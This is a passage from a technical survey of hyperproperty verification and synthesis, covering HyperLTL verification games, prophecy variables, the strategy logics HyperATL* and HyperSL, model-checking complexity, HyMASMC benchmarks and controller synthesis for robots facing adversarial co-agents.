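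Winter and Zimmermann prove that an algorithm can decide whether a true formula has computable Skolem functions. If it does, finite-state machines with a bounded delay between input and output can compute them. These machines are useless as controllers, because a controller has to pick a gate without waiting. Winter and Zimmermann intend them for explaining why a formula is false, where the delay does no harm. The explanation is given by Skolem functions for the formula's negation. In the parking game with one co-agent, the fixed-plan reading is false, and the Skolem function for its negation maps "drive left" to "park left" and "drive right" to "park right", which gives the designer an attack on every plan. A neural network can also serve as a Skolem function, as the section on training describes.

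### Verification as a game

Under the semantics of a HyperLTL formula ∀π. ∃π′, the choice of π′ may depend on all of π, so the formula allows foresight. Winter and Zimmermann (2025), in *Prophecies all the Way*, describe this as a game in which a falsifier picks the entire trace π and a verifier answers with an entire trace π′. The verifier has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, but both players have uncountably many moves to choose from. The classical algorithm works on automata instead. It has to complement them, which means building an automaton that accepts exactly what the original rejects and can be exponentially larger. Finkbeiner notes in his survey that each quantifier alternation adds another exponential to the complexity.

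In 2019 Coenen and colleagues proposed a game that takes less computation to solve, in which the players build their traces one step at a time. In the version Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022) give in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*, the refuter moves through one copy of the system to produce π, and the verifier moves through a second copy to produce π′. In each round the refuter takes one step and then the verifier takes one. An automaton reads the labels of both traces as they grow, and it accepts the two infinite traces exactly when they satisfy the temporal part of the formula. The verifier wins if the automaton accepts. A position in this game consists of a state in each copy, a state of the automaton and whose turn it is. There are finitely many positions, and an algorithm can find the winner in time polynomial in the size of the system.

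The method is sound because a winning strategy for the verifier builds a suitable π′ for every π, so it is a Skolem function and the formula is true. The strategy is also a certificate, since checking a given strategy is often easier than finding one.

But the method is incomplete, because the verifier can lose even though the formula is true. Beutner and Finkbeiner's example is a system that can produce every trace over one proposition *a*, with the formula

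∀π. ∃π′. G(a_π′ ↔ X a_π)

The formula is true because π′ can be π shifted by one step. The game, however, is the announcement game repeated forever. The verifier must decide whether *a* holds on π′ before the refuter makes its next move, and the refuter can then do the opposite.

The need for foresight can be harder to spot when the formula contains no X to refer to the future. In another of their examples, a program first chooses freely between two branches, one that outputs the next secret bit and one that outputs its opposite. The program satisfies generalised noninterference because, for any combination of secret and output, one of the branches fits. The verifier still loses, because it has to choose a branch before the refuter reveals which combination it must match.

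Such a defeat matters if π′ is the controller's own behaviour, because the formula may then be true only for a controller that can see the future. It doesn't matter in a secrecy formula, where π′ only has to exist so that an observer can't rule it out, and nobody has to produce it in real time.

A win for the verifier also needs careful interpretation, because the refuter moves first in each round and the verifier sees the move. The verifier can therefore win the two-gate game by picking whichever gate the refuter has just left free, which no controller can do if the picks are simultaneous. The two environments of Alur and colleagues differ in the same way, since only one of them sees the other agent's latest choice. A designer can fix the model by making the co-agent's pick appear in its label one step late and comparing the controller's pick with the co-agent's next label. The verifier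 then has to choose first and loses, which is the correct result for simultaneous picks.

### Prophecies

When the verifier loses even though the property holds, extra information can let it win. A prophecy is a set of possible futures for the refuter's traces, and at every step the verifier learns whether the actual future will lie in that set. In the shifted-trace example, the verifier needs only the prophecy "*a* holds on π at the next step" to win.

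No oracle is necessary for this. Beutner and Finkbeiner add a new proposition *p* to the system, a prophecy variable, and let the refuter set it to true or false at each step. They then weaken the formula:

∀π. ∃π′. G(p_π ↔ X a_π) → G(a_π′ ↔ X a_π)

If the refuter ever sets *p* wrongly, the part before the arrow is false and the verifier wins. Beutner and Finkbeiner compare this to a binding contract about what the refuter will do. Adding *p* doesn't change whether the formula is true, so a win for the verifier in the new game still proves the original formula.

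Their main result is that for every true formula in which all the "for all" quantifiers come first, finitely many prophecies let the verifier win. The construction is simplest when any violation of the temporal part shows up after finitely many steps. In that case, it adds one prophecy for each pair of a system state and an automaton state, which is true if some continuation from that system state would still satisfy the formula. The verifier always moves to a state whose prophecy is true.

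This breaks down for a formula such as

∀π. ∃π′. G F(a_π′ ↔ X a_π)

which requires infinitely many correct predictions and tolerates any number of wrong ones in between. Every move is safe, since the verifier can always be right later, so the prophecies permit it to put off being right forever. Beutner and Finkbeiner replace them with prophecies that single out the moves from which the next success can come soonest. LTL is also too weak a language for all the prophecies that may be needed. It can't express that *b* holds at some even position, for example, and in one of their examples the verifier has to know exactly that. Their prototype handled only small systems, although Winter and Zimmermann credit it with settling some cases that no earlier tool could.

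Prophecies are dangerous in a formula about a controller. The prophecy "the co-agent will pick left in this round" makes the two-gate game trivial, and the proof does not apply to a controller that lacks this information. The prophecy is legitimate only if something in the real system makes the contract binding. For example, if warehouse robots must reserve a lane before entering it and barriers enforce the reservations, a controller may rely on the reservations of even malicious robots.

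### More than one alternation

The step-by-step game has a different fault when "there exists" comes first. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, give this example, again for a system that can produce every trace over *a*:

∃π₁. ∀π₂. (X X X a_π₁) ↔ (X X a_π₂)

The formula is false, because for any fixed π₁ there is a π₂ that doesn't match it. But in the game, the refuter chooses the relevant step of π₂ one round before the verifier has to choose that of π₁, so the verifier can copy it and win. The method therefore certifies a false formula and is no longer sound.

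This is the parking game in another form. The verifier's win proves the strategy reading, but the formula expresses the fixed-plan reading. A designer who wants the strategy reading can use this game unchanged, as long as the verifier moves first in every round.

To check the formula as written, the game has to limit what the players see. Beutner and Finkbeiner presented this idea at the AAMAS 2025 conference in an extended abstract, *Multiplayer Games With Incomplete Information for Hyperproperty Verification*, which precedes the longer paper. Each trace in the formula has its own player, and the players of the ∃ traces form a coalition. A player sees only its own trace and the traces to its left in the formula. In the example above, the player of π₁ can't see π₂, so its strategy amounts to one fixed trace, and it loses.

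In a formula with three traces, ∀π₁. ∃π₂. ∀π₃, the player who chooses π₂ sees π₁ but not π₃. If π₁ and π₃ are the behaviours of two co-agents, the game describes a controller that can watch one of them and must handle the other without seeing it.

The extended abstract's example uses four traces to formalise the claim that, on some execution, agent *i* knows that agent *j* doesn't know whether a property holds. The formula begins with ∃π₁. ∀π₂. ∃π₃. ∃π₄ and requires that, for every π₂ that agent *i* can't tell apart from π₁, there are two traces that agent *j* can't tell apart from π₂, one where the property holds and one where it fails. A robot with a secret destination might need this if it has to be sure that an observer still doesn't know where it is going. The player of π₁ sees none of the other traces, and the player of π₄ sees them all.

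No algorithm can find the winner of every game in which several players have incomplete information. An algorithm can do so for these games because the information is hierarchical, meaning that each player sees everything that the players further to the left see. For any string of quantifiers, a win for the coalition proves the formula.

The reverse is true for formulas of the form ∃…∀, where the coalition wins whenever the formula is true. For ∀…∃ formulas, the game is the same as before, with the same gaps. But the negation of a ∀…∃ formula has the form ∃…∀, so the method can decide every formula with a single alternation exactly, though this requires solving a game with incomplete information. Searching only for memoryless strategies takes less computation. If one of them wins, the formula is true, but if none does, the formula could be true or false.

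Prophecies carry over to these games, but a player's prophecies may concern only the traces to its left, because otherwise they would reveal what the game is supposed to hide. Beutner and Finkbeiner conjecture that finitely many prophecies are again always enough. Winter and Zimmermann prove this for a closely related game and show how to compute the prophecies. However, their construction has to complement automata to stop the prophecies from leaking information, and the games were meant to avoid complementation. Whether the construction can be changed to avoid it is an open question.

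## Logics that quantify over strategies

HyperLTL can't express the strategy reading, which needs a logic with quantifiers over strategies. ATL\* has such quantifiers, but its formulas can describe only one play at a time. Raven Beutner and Bernd Finkbeiner have extended it to HyperATL\*, HyperATL\*_S and HyperSL, which can compare plays in increasingly flexible ways. Model checking takes much more computation for these logics than for ATL\*, and it is undecidable for full HyperSL.

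### From ATL\* to HyperATL\*

ATL\* has two strategy quantifiers. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that coalition A can make ψ true whatever the other agents do. The formula ⟦A⟧ψ means that A can't prevent ψ, i.e. for any strategies that A chooses, the other agents have strategies that lead to a play where ψ is true.

In the two-gate game, the controller can't force success, so ⟦controller⟧ G ¬passed is true. The co-agent can't force failure either, so ⟨⟨co-agent⟩⟩ G ¬passed is false. Both results hold because whichever agent fixes its deterministic strategy first can lose to the other.

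In ATL\*, a nested strategy quantifier starts a new play and discards the old one, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ means the same as ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ, as Beutner and Finkbeiner point out. ATL\* can express the worst-case guarantee, but it can't compare an attacked play with an honest one.

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2021), in *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperATL\*, which gives each play a name. (They call plays "paths".) The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. φ is true if the agents in A have strategies such that every resulting path satisfies φ when it takes the name π. Since φ can contain further quantifiers and still refer to π, it can compare paths. If A is empty, the quantifier is the ∀π of HyperLTL, and if A contains every agent, it is ∃π. HyperATL\* therefore includes both HyperLTL and ATL\*. It can also compare two coalitions:

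⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. ⟦B⟧π′. (¬work_π′) U (work_π ∧ ¬work_π′)

This means that coalition A can get work started strictly earlier than coalition B can guarantee.

A coalition chooses its strategies after the paths further to the left are complete, but on its own path it can't see the future. Beutner and Finkbeiner show what this changes with a scheduler that hands each secret input to one of two subprograms. One subprogram leaks information unless the input is even, and the other leaks unless it is odd. Like the program with two branches in the previous section, this system satisfies generalised noninterference only thanks to foresight. A real scheduler has to choose before the input arrives, so it can't avoid leaks. HyperATL\* can express a requirement that this system fails:

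∀π. ⟨⟨scheduler⟩⟩π′. G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

For every path π, the scheduler must be able to reproduce the outputs of π on a second path π′, whatever secret inputs arrive on π′. *HyperATL* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) proves that this requirement implies generalised noninterference if every input is possible at every step.

HyperATL\* can also build several paths side by side. In [⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. ⟨⟨B⟩⟩π′] φ, the brackets mean that both coalitions see the current state of both paths and neither sees the future of the other path. The formula [∀π. ∃π′] φ then expresses the step-by-step verification game from the previous section. This formula implies ∀π. ∃π′. φ, which is what it means for the method to be sound.

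The brackets also help when two runs differ only in speed. One example is a program that reads a secret bit in every loop and then flips its output, either directly or through a temporary variable, depending on the bit. It violates observational determinism because the flips happen at slightly different times. If no observer could notice the difference, the designer can add an agent "sched" that may pause the program for a step, and require

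[⟨⟨sched⟩⟩π. ⟨⟨sched⟩⟩π′] fair_π ∧ fair_π′ ∧ G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here "fair" means that the program keeps moving, since otherwise the agent could pause both copies forever. The program satisfies this formula.

HyperATL\* models can also divide each step into stages, so that some agents see others' moves before choosing their own. If the controller in the two-gate game moves in a later stage than the co-agent, the formula ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩π. F passed_π becomes true.

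HyperATL\* cannot require a controller to use the same strategy on two paths. A designer might try to express bounded degradation as

⟨⟨controller⟩⟩π. ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩π′. (G honest_π′) → G(goal_π′ → X^d goal_π)

But the controller chooses a new strategy for the benchmark π′ and can do badly there on purpose. Beutner and Finkbeiner accept this limit because if a logic could require a single strategy whose outcomes together satisfy a hyperproperty, its model checking would include HyperLTL synthesis, which is undecidable even for very simple formulas.

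### Agents that share a strategy

HyperATL\*_S can force several agents to follow the same strategy. Each quantifier may carry a list of pairs of agents that must do so, where both agents in a pair belong to the coalition or both are outside it. Beutner and Finkbeiner give an example with a team of robots:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩_same π. ⟦A⟧π′. (¬target_π′) U target_π

The subscript "same" means that all robots in A share one strategy on π. The formula requires that they reach the target at least as early as they could guarantee with separate strategies. An operator who wants to install one strategy on every robot can use the formula to check whether doing so delays them.

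Requiring the agents outside the coalition to share a strategy makes the attacker weaker. In the parking game with two co-agents, ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩π. F passed_π is false because the co-agents can cover both gates. The formula becomes true if they have to share a strategy. A strategy is a function of the history of the whole system, so two agents with the same strategy take the same action at every step. Both co-agents then park at the same gate and leave the other free.

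Requiring agents to share a strategy is more restrictive than requiring them to run the same software. Two copies of one program could read their own serial numbers and park at different gates. A designer who modelled them as agents with a shared strategy would prove a guarantee that the real system doesn't have.

The constraint connects different agents on one path. It still can't connect the controller's strategy on one path to its strategy on another.

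### HyperSL and chance

HyperSL names strategies as well as paths, and a formula can use the same strategy name more than once. In [π : (s, m), π′ : (s, h)], the controller follows *s* on both paths. The quantifiers can also come in any order, whereas in HyperATL\* each path comes from one coalition's choice followed by the choice of everyone else. Both features are needed to express a Nash equilibrium among agents that want to reach their goals early. In such an equilibrium, no agent can reach its goal strictly sooner by changing only its own strategy, so the formula has to compare two paths on which all the other agents follow the same strategies.

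The order of the quantifiers is important in the example of Beutner and Finkbeiner with the robot, the adversary that pushes it, and chance, which picks the robot's actual location. Without any demand for speed, the requirement is

∃x. ∀y. ∃z. (F goal_π)[π : (x, y, z)]

Since ∃z comes last, chance's strategy *z* may depend on both the robot's strategy *x* and the adversary's strategy *y*. The formula is true if at least one such *z* takes the robot to the goal, so it treats random outcomes as if they were chosen to help the robot, with knowledge of *x* and *y*.

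Suppose the robot is on ice, one step from its goal, and every attempt to reach the goal ends either there or back where the robot started, whatever the adversary does. The formula is true because the first attempt can succeed by chance, and it would still be true if only one attempt in a million succeeded.

A pessimistic designer would write ∀z instead of ∃z. This treats chance as adversarial, and the requirement becomes ATL\*'s ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F goal. On the ice this is false, because chance can send the robot back every time. The pessimistic reading can therefore reject a robot that reaches its goal with probability 1, as this one would if each attempt succeeded with probability one half. Logics for stochastic games, such as the one in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (2025), use actual probabilities instead.

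In a third version, ∃x. ∃z. ∀y, chance still cooperates with the robot, but its choice cannot depend on the adversary's current push. This matters if the push determines which of chance's options leads to the goal. The robot and chance then face the same difficulty as the controller in the two-gate game.

The version in the discussion of bounded degradation also requires the robot to arrive at least as early as on any other path:

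∃x. ∀y. ∃z. ∀a. ∀b. ∀c. ((¬goal_π′) U goal_π)[π : (x, y, z), π′ : (a, b, c)]

On the ice, this formula is still true, since no path needs fewer steps than a successful first attempt.

With ∀z in place of ∃z, the robot would have to be as fast with the worst luck as any path is with the best luck. Hardly any robot on a slippery floor could do this. A fairer comparison gives both paths the same adversary and the same luck, [π : (x, y, z), π′ : (a, y, z)], which is the low-regret requirement. But this requirement uses y and z on both paths, which the algorithm described next doesn't allow.

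### Model checking one path at a time

The algorithm works for a fragment of HyperSL called HyperSL[SPE] (short for "single path elimination"). A formula is in this fragment if its quantifier prefix can be split into consecutive blocks, one for each path, and each path uses only strategies from its own block. The robot formula qualifies, because the strategies in ∃x. ∀y. ∃z produce π and those in ∀a. ∀b. ∀c produce π′. HyperATL\*_S formulas also translate into the fragment, because each of their quantifiers becomes a block.

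Beutner and Finkbeiner remove the paths one at a time, starting with the last:

1. Translate the temporal part of the formula into an automaton that reads all the paths in parallel and accepts them if they satisfy it.
2. Make this automaton deterministic and combine it with the game structure. The new automaton doesn't read the last path. It generates that path itself by playing the game.
3. At each step of the game, replace the block's quantifiers over strategies with choices of actions. "There is a strategy" becomes "for some action", and "for all strategies" becomes "for every action".
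4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next path to the left, until no paths remain. The last automaton has only one possible input, an endless row of blanks. The formula is true if the automaton accepts this input and false if it accepts nothing.

Step 3 produces an alternating automaton. At a "for some action" choice, at least one possible continuation must be accepting, and at a "for every action" choice, all of them must be. For the robot's first block, each step has the form "for some move of the robot, for every push, for some outcome".

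In the two-gate game, the worst-case guarantee has the single block ∃s. ∀m, so each round has the form "for some pick of the controller, for every pick of the co-agent". The co-agent can always match the controller's gate, which leads to the next round. After *H* rounds of this the game is in the state "failed", so the automaton accepts nothing and the formula is false. With ∀m. ∃s, each round has the form "for every pick of the co-agent, for some pick of the controller", so the controller can pass in the first round and the formula is true.

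Step 3 needs justification, because a strategy can use the entire history, while the automaton chooses only one action at a time. Beutner and Finkbeiner rely on a theorem about concurrent parity games, which are played on states and have the kind of winning condition that these automata use. In these games, an agent with an "exists" quantifier needs to know only the current position and the current actions of the agents quantified before it. The position includes the state of the deterministic automaton, which records everything relevant about the past. Once the algorithm has built a path, it can discard the strategies that produced it, because no other path uses them.

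Beutner and Finkbeiner work through a two-path example with the scheduler and two workers from the discussion of coalitions. The formula requires that the three agents together can start work on π strictly earlier than the scheduler and the first worker alone can guarantee on π′. Removing π′ leaves an automaton that accepts π exactly if work starts after one step, because the second worker can then make π′ slower by not asking for work. Otherwise, the scheduler and the first worker can start just as early on π′ without help. Removing π then reduces the formula to whether the three agents together can start work after one step. They can, so the formula is true.

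Step 2 takes the most computation. Making an alternating automaton with *n* states deterministic can produce a number of states that is doubly exponential in *n*, so each block can add two exponentials to the running time. Checking a formula with *m* blocks is therefore in 2m-EXPTIME, meaning that the running time is bounded by a tower of 2*m* exponentials. For one block, this is the known complexity of ATL\*. The robot formula has two blocks, so its tower has four exponentials. The problem is also (2m − 1)-EXPSPACE-hard, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

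### Experiments with HyMASMC

Beutner and Finkbeiner implemented the algorithm in a tool called HyMASMC. They first compared it with an older tool, MCMAS-SL[1G], on a property that needs only one path. In that test a scheduler has to make sure that none of several processes waits forever. Beutner and Finkbeiner report these times:

| Processes | States | Reachable states | MCMAS-SL[1G] | HyMASMC |
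|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 9 | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |
| 3 | 432 | 21 | 6.71 s | 1.9 s |
| 4 | 2,592 | 49 | 313.7 s | 24.5 s |
| 5 | 15,552 | 113 | more than 1 hour | 332.1 s |

HyMASMC is faster with three or more processes, largely because it uses an efficient automata library. But its running time grows about 13-fold from three processes to four, and again from four to five, while the number of reachable states only slightly more than doubles each time.

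The second test used random formulas on nine models from the literature, with ten formulas of each type per model. On eight of the models, secrecy formulas took at most 0.6 seconds on average, good-enough formulas at most 3.4 seconds, and random formulas with four paths at most 32.6 seconds. The ninth model, with about 15,000 states, was too large for the tool. Beutner and Finkbeiner don't claim all of these formulas make sense for the models, so the test measures speed more than usefulness.

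The last test checked the robot formula with earliest arrival on random planning problems. HyMASMC needed 14.2 seconds for problems with 40 states and 104.6 seconds for 110 states, and it exceeded the 120-second limit at 120 states. The time grows roughly with the square of the number of states, which is far better than the worst-case bound. But 110 states can represent only one robot on a 10-by-11 grid. Adding a second robot that can be in any cell raises the number to 12,100.

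### One strategy on two paths

The restriction to one path per strategy weakens some requirements in a way that is easy to miss. In the secrecy formulas of the second test, the other path that protects the secret has its own block, so it may come from a different strategy.

A robot could pick the left gate for one depot and the right gate for the other. When it picks left, the system also has a path on which a robot bound for the other depot picks left, and the formula counts this path as protection. But the first robot's strategy never produces that path, so an observer who knows the strategy learns the depot from the robot's first pick. To protect against such an observer, the formula has to use the same *s* on both paths, which puts it outside the fragment.

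Bounded degradation has the same problem. With the proposition "honest" in the model, HyperSL expresses it as

∃s. ∀m. ∀m′. ((G honest_π′) → G(goal_π′ → X^d goal_π))[π : (s, m), π′ : (s, m′)]

Both paths use *s*, but ∃s can belong to only one block, so the formula as written isn't in HyperSL[SPE]. Low regret and dominance aren't in it either, because they use *m* on both paths.

Formulas of this general shape can be undecidable. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that no algorithm can decide every formula of the form

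∃x. ∃y. ∀z. ∀w. ψ[π : (x, z), π′ : (y, w)]

In the proof, ψ forces *x* and *y* to act as a single strategy by requiring equal outputs on the two paths for as long as the inputs are equal. The formula then requires one controller whose runs, compared in pairs, satisfy a given hyperproperty. Deciding whether such a controller exists is the undecidable synthesis problem that HyperATL\* was designed to avoid.

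This doesn't prove that bounded degradation is undecidable, because the result covers all possible choices of ψ and bounded degradation has only one. In fact, it can be reduced to formulas about single paths. Ignore controllers that satisfy it only because they never reach the goal among honest co-agents. For any other controller that satisfies it, let *N* be the number of steps on its fastest honest run. All its runs, attacked or honest, must then reach the goal by step *N* + *d*. Conversely, any controller that never arrives before step *N* among honest co-agents, and always arrives by step *N* + *d*, satisfies bounded degradation. For a given *N* of at least 1, ATL\* can express this:

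⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ (((G honest) → ¬X^(N−1) goal) ∧ X^(N+d) goal)

For *N* = 0, the second half is enough.

To search for a suitable *N*, an algorithm can work backwards from step *N* − 1, computing at each step the set of states from which the controller can still succeed. Each step back uses the same calculation, and a finite game has only finitely many sets of states, so the sets eventually repeat and the search can stop.

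The reduction works because bounded degradation compares only arrival times, so a single number can replace the second path. It does not work for secrecy, which compares everything the observer sees. Beutner and Finkbeiner also expect model checking to remain decidable when a strategy occurs on several paths but each part of the temporal formula refers to only one of them.

### Partial observation

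In all of these logics, a strategy can depend on the complete state of the system. This is a safe assumption about the malicious coalition, since a controller that withstands attackers who see everything also withstands attackers who see less. But the controller itself may not have this information, and a robot can't follow a strategy that depends on a co-agent's position if its sensors can't detect that position.

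HyperSL can express the controller's limited view without new operators, because the requirement that the controller act the same way on plays that look the same to it is a hyperproperty. To express this requirement, Beutner and Finkbeiner first change the model so that each state has a unique label and records every agent's latest action. This multiplies the number of states by the number of joint actions, which is 4 in the two-gate game but 2,048 for a controller and ten co-agents with two actions each.

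For a controller with two actions, the proposition "act" can record which one it took last. Let "alike" stand for a formula which is true when the controller can't tell the current states of the two paths apart. The condition on *s* is then

∀m. ∀m′. ((X(act_π ↔ act_π′)) W ¬alike)[π : (s, m), π′ : (s, m′)]

The operator W is a weaker form of U that is also true if its left side holds forever. The controller must take the same action on both paths until they look different to it, if they ever do. A designer requires a strategy that acts on partial observation by writing ∃s and adding this condition to the requirement.

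If the controller sees nothing, "alike" is always true, so *s* has to take the same actions on every path. The strategy reading then becomes the fixed-plan reading, and the controller can't guarantee success in the parking game with one co-agent.

With this condition, HyperSL can express everything that strategy logic with partial observation can. Model checking is undecidable for that logic, so it is also undecidable for HyperSL. The condition is not in HyperSL[SPE] because it uses *s* on two paths.

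Some kinds of partial observation are still manageable, such as the hierarchical information in the previous section's games. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) leaves open whether the decidable fragments of HyperSL correspond to interesting classes of properties under partial observation.

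## Synthesising a controller from the specification

Model checking a formula that begins with ∃s determines whether a suitable controller exists, but the designer also needs the controller itself. An algorithm that computes one takes as input a model of everything that could happen, a division of the model's choices into the controller's and everybody else's, and a formula. If the designer limits the controller's memory or the length of the runs, synthesis is decidable for all of HyperLTL. Without such a limit, no algorithm can handle every formula with two universal quantifiers.

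### Deleting transitions from a plant

Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner study a version of synthesis that deletes controllable transitions from a finite plant until the remaining plant satisfies a HyperLTL formula. Every state must keep at least one outgoing transition, because otherwise a controller could avoid a difficult situation by stopping the whole system.

This problem is decidable for every HyperLTL formula, because a finite plant has only finitely many sets of controllable transitions to delete, and model checking can test the plant that remains after each deletion. A state with exactly two transitions, both controllable, allows three options (keep either one or both), so ten such states give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidates.

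The result is limited because a controller of this kind has no memory beyond what the plant's states record. Suppose a robot must keep visiting two stations, left and right, and returns to a hub after each visit. If synthesis deletes the transition to either station, the robot never visits that station. If it deletes neither, the plant still has a trace on which the robot always goes left. The algorithm therefore reports that no controller exists, although a robot that alternates between the stations would meet the requirement. To allow alternation, the designer has to add states that record which station the robot visited last.

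The cost of synthesis depends on the formula's quantifiers and on the shape of the plant. In a tree, two runs never meet again after they separate, as in a protocol with a fixed number of rounds whose states record every earlier move. In an acyclic plant, runs may merge, but they can't return to an earlier state. A general plant may contain loops. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner measure the cost in the size of the plant, since plants are usually much larger than formulas:

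| Quantifiers | Tree | Acyclic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| only ∃ | L | NL | NL |
| two or more ∀, no ∃ | NP | NP | NP |
| ∃…∃ and then one ∀ | L | at most Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| one ∀ and then ∃…∃ | P | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| *k* ≥ 2 alternations, ∃ first | NP | Σₖᵖ | (*k* − 1)-EXPSPACE |
| *k* ≥ 2 alternations, ∀ first | NP | Σₖ₊₁ᵖ | (*k* − 1)-EXPSPACE |

Problems in L and NL need very little memory, and those in P take polynomial time. For problems in NP, an algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly, but all known methods of finding one can take exponential time. The classes Σ₂ᵖ, Σ₃ᵖ and so on lie above NP, and each adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". PSPACE allows polynomial memory, and (*k* − 1)-EXPSPACE allows memory bounded by a tower of *k* − 1 exponentials.

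For purely existential formulas, synthesis is the same problem as model checking, since deleting transitions can't create a missing run. The row with only universal quantifiers matters more for robustness, because bounded degradation has the form ∀π. ∀π′. It is NP-complete even on trees. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a plant. The puzzle asks for truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". In the plant, the adversary picks a clause, and the controller picks one of its three parts to make true. Each variable has its own position on the trace, where "pos" marks the choice to make it true and "neg" the choice to make it false. The formula is

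∀π. ∀π′. G(¬pos_π ∨ ¬neg_π′)

The hyperproperty requires the controller's replies on different branches of the tree to agree, so the controller cannot make x₂ true in reply to one clause and false in reply to another. Any controller that satisfies the hyperproperty therefore solves the puzzle. If the requirement were a trace property, the controller could choose its reply to each clause separately.

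This difficulty depends on the adversary. If every transition were controllable, synthesis could keep a single trace, and the formula would compare that trace only with itself. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner point out that this easier problem, known as program repair, is in L for ∀∀ formulas on trees.

### An example with two untrustworthy parties

Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner illustrate synthesis with a protocol in which A sends B a message and neither can later deny having taken part. B should receive evidence from A that A sent the message, and A should receive evidence from B that it arrived. Either might cheat, so a trusted third party T mediates. The three take turns for a fixed number of rounds, so the plant is a tree. Only T's moves are controllable.

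The formula, which has the form ∃π. ∀π′, requires a run π on which the message and both pieces of evidence arrive. On every run π′ where A acts as it does on π, either both pieces of evidence must arrive or neither, whatever B does. The same must hold with A and B swapped.

One correct T waits for the message and A's evidence, forwards the message, waits for B's evidence, and only then hands over both pieces of evidence. If T sent A's evidence to B before receiving B's, B could quit and keep it.

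But the formula also allows a strange solution in which T hands out both pieces of evidence after A has sent the message directly to B, even though T can't observe that step. This is possible because deleting transitions lets T's behaviour depend on its exact position in the tree. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner therefore add a ∀∀ condition: if T receives the same messages on two runs, it must act the same way on both. This partial-observation condition makes model checking undecidable for HyperSL, but it doesn't cause undecidability here because the plant already limits T's memory.

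Even the extended specification has an undesirable solution. The plant lets T send either piece of evidence at any of its turns, so T could send both every time, whatever A and B do. Neither party would ever have evidence without the other, but T would also certify exchanges that never happened. To exclude this solution, the designer would have to change the plant so that T can forward only what it has received.

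### Synthesis from the formula alone

A designer may have no plant, only a formula and a list of input and output propositions. The controller can then be any function from input histories to outputs. As Finkbeiner explains, synthesis for formulas whose only quantifier is one ∀ is ordinary LTL synthesis, which is decidable. Synthesis is also decidable for formulas with only existential quantifiers, or with existential quantifiers followed by one ∀. It is undecidable in general for formulas with two or more universal quantifiers.

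Two universal quantifiers are enough to express who knows what. Let *a* be the input of one robot and *c* its output. The formula

∀π. ∀π′. (a_π ↮ a_π′) R (c_π ↔ c_π′)

requires *c* to be equal on both traces up to and including the first step where *a* differs. (R, "release", requires its right side to hold until its left side has become true, and forever if it never does.) The robot's output can therefore depend only on its own earlier inputs. With a similar condition for a second robot that has a different sensor, and a goal for the two together, synthesis has to find two controllers that don't see each other's inputs. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that this problem, distributed synthesis, is undecidable.

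Unlike in the plant version, nothing bounds the controllers' memory. An algorithm can test controllers with one state, then two, and so on, but failure at one size doesn't show that all larger controllers fail. This search, called bounded synthesis, is useful even though it may never end. To detect impossible specifications, the algorithm can simultaneously look for a set of input sequences on which every strategy violates the formula. Because the problem is undecidable, neither search finishes for some formulas.

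Finkbeiner also describes how to combine the two approaches. An algorithm first computes the most permissive strategy for a safety requirement, which rules out only what it must to meet that requirement. Controller synthesis then takes this strategy as the plant and deletes the transitions that violate the hyperproperty.

### Planning against every path of an adversary

*Multi-Agent Path Planning with Hyperproperties* (2020) limits the length of the runs instead of the controller's memory. All paths end within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. For a robot without adversaries, a typical requirement is

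∃π. ∀τ. (¬goal_τ) U goal_π

which asks for a path that reaches the goal at least as early as every other path. Since ∃π comes first, a solver that finds the formula true also returns the path. With adversaries, the requirement becomes

∀π′₁ … ∀π′ₘ. ∃π₁ … ∃πₙ. ψ

where the π′ are the adversaries' paths and the π are those of the controllable robots. Each path can come from a different model, so the formula can pit a fast robot against a slow truck.

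The method translates the problem into a quantified Boolean formula, in which each true-or-false variable is bound by "for all" or "there exists". On a 10-by-10 grid, ten variables describe each position on a path. Four encode the column, four encode the row, one records whether the robot has reached the goal, and one records whether it has halted. A path of 13 steps has 14 positions, so it needs 140 variables. The formula is true when, for all values of the adversary's variables that describe a legal path, there are values of the robot's variables that describe a legal path and satisfy ψ. A general-purpose solver then decides whether the formula is true.

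In the moving-obstacle experiment, a robot has to reach its goal without colliding with another robot that tries to block it. In the pursuer-evader experiment, an evader moves through a network of nine sensors. Each sensor can record when the evader passes and point to a neighbouring sensor, which creates a trail for a faster pursuer to follow. The running times on a laptop were:

| Experiment | Quantifiers | Cells | Horizon | Time |
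|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | ∀∃ | 100 | 13 | 1.3 s |
| Moving obstacle | ∀∃ | 400 | 35 | 45.0 s |
| Moving obstacle | ∀∃ | 1,600 | 55 | 840.7 s |
| Pursuer and evader | ∀∃∃ | 9 | 7 | 0.5 s |

The two largest grids have 400 and 1,600 cells, while HyMASMC reached only 110 states for its robot formula. But much of the method's speed comes from solving an easier problem. The ∀∃ order lets the robot's path depend on the adversary's entire future path, so a positive answer doesn't show that a robot could get past an obstacle it watches one step at a time. *Multi-Agent Path Planning with Hyperproperties* defines a control policy as a function from complete action sequences to complete action sequences.

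The pursuer has the same advantage. The game description lets it read only the sensor at its current location, but the formula lets its path depend on everything the evader will do. The solution found here matches a known tracking method in which the pursuer follows the evader's trail, which requires no foresight. The positive answer alone would not have shown that the pursuer can do without foresight.

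A positive answer also doesn't come with a plan. The solver can produce a reply to one adversary path that the user picks, but there are too many paths for it to list a reply to each. Anyone deploying a robot still has to build the controller.

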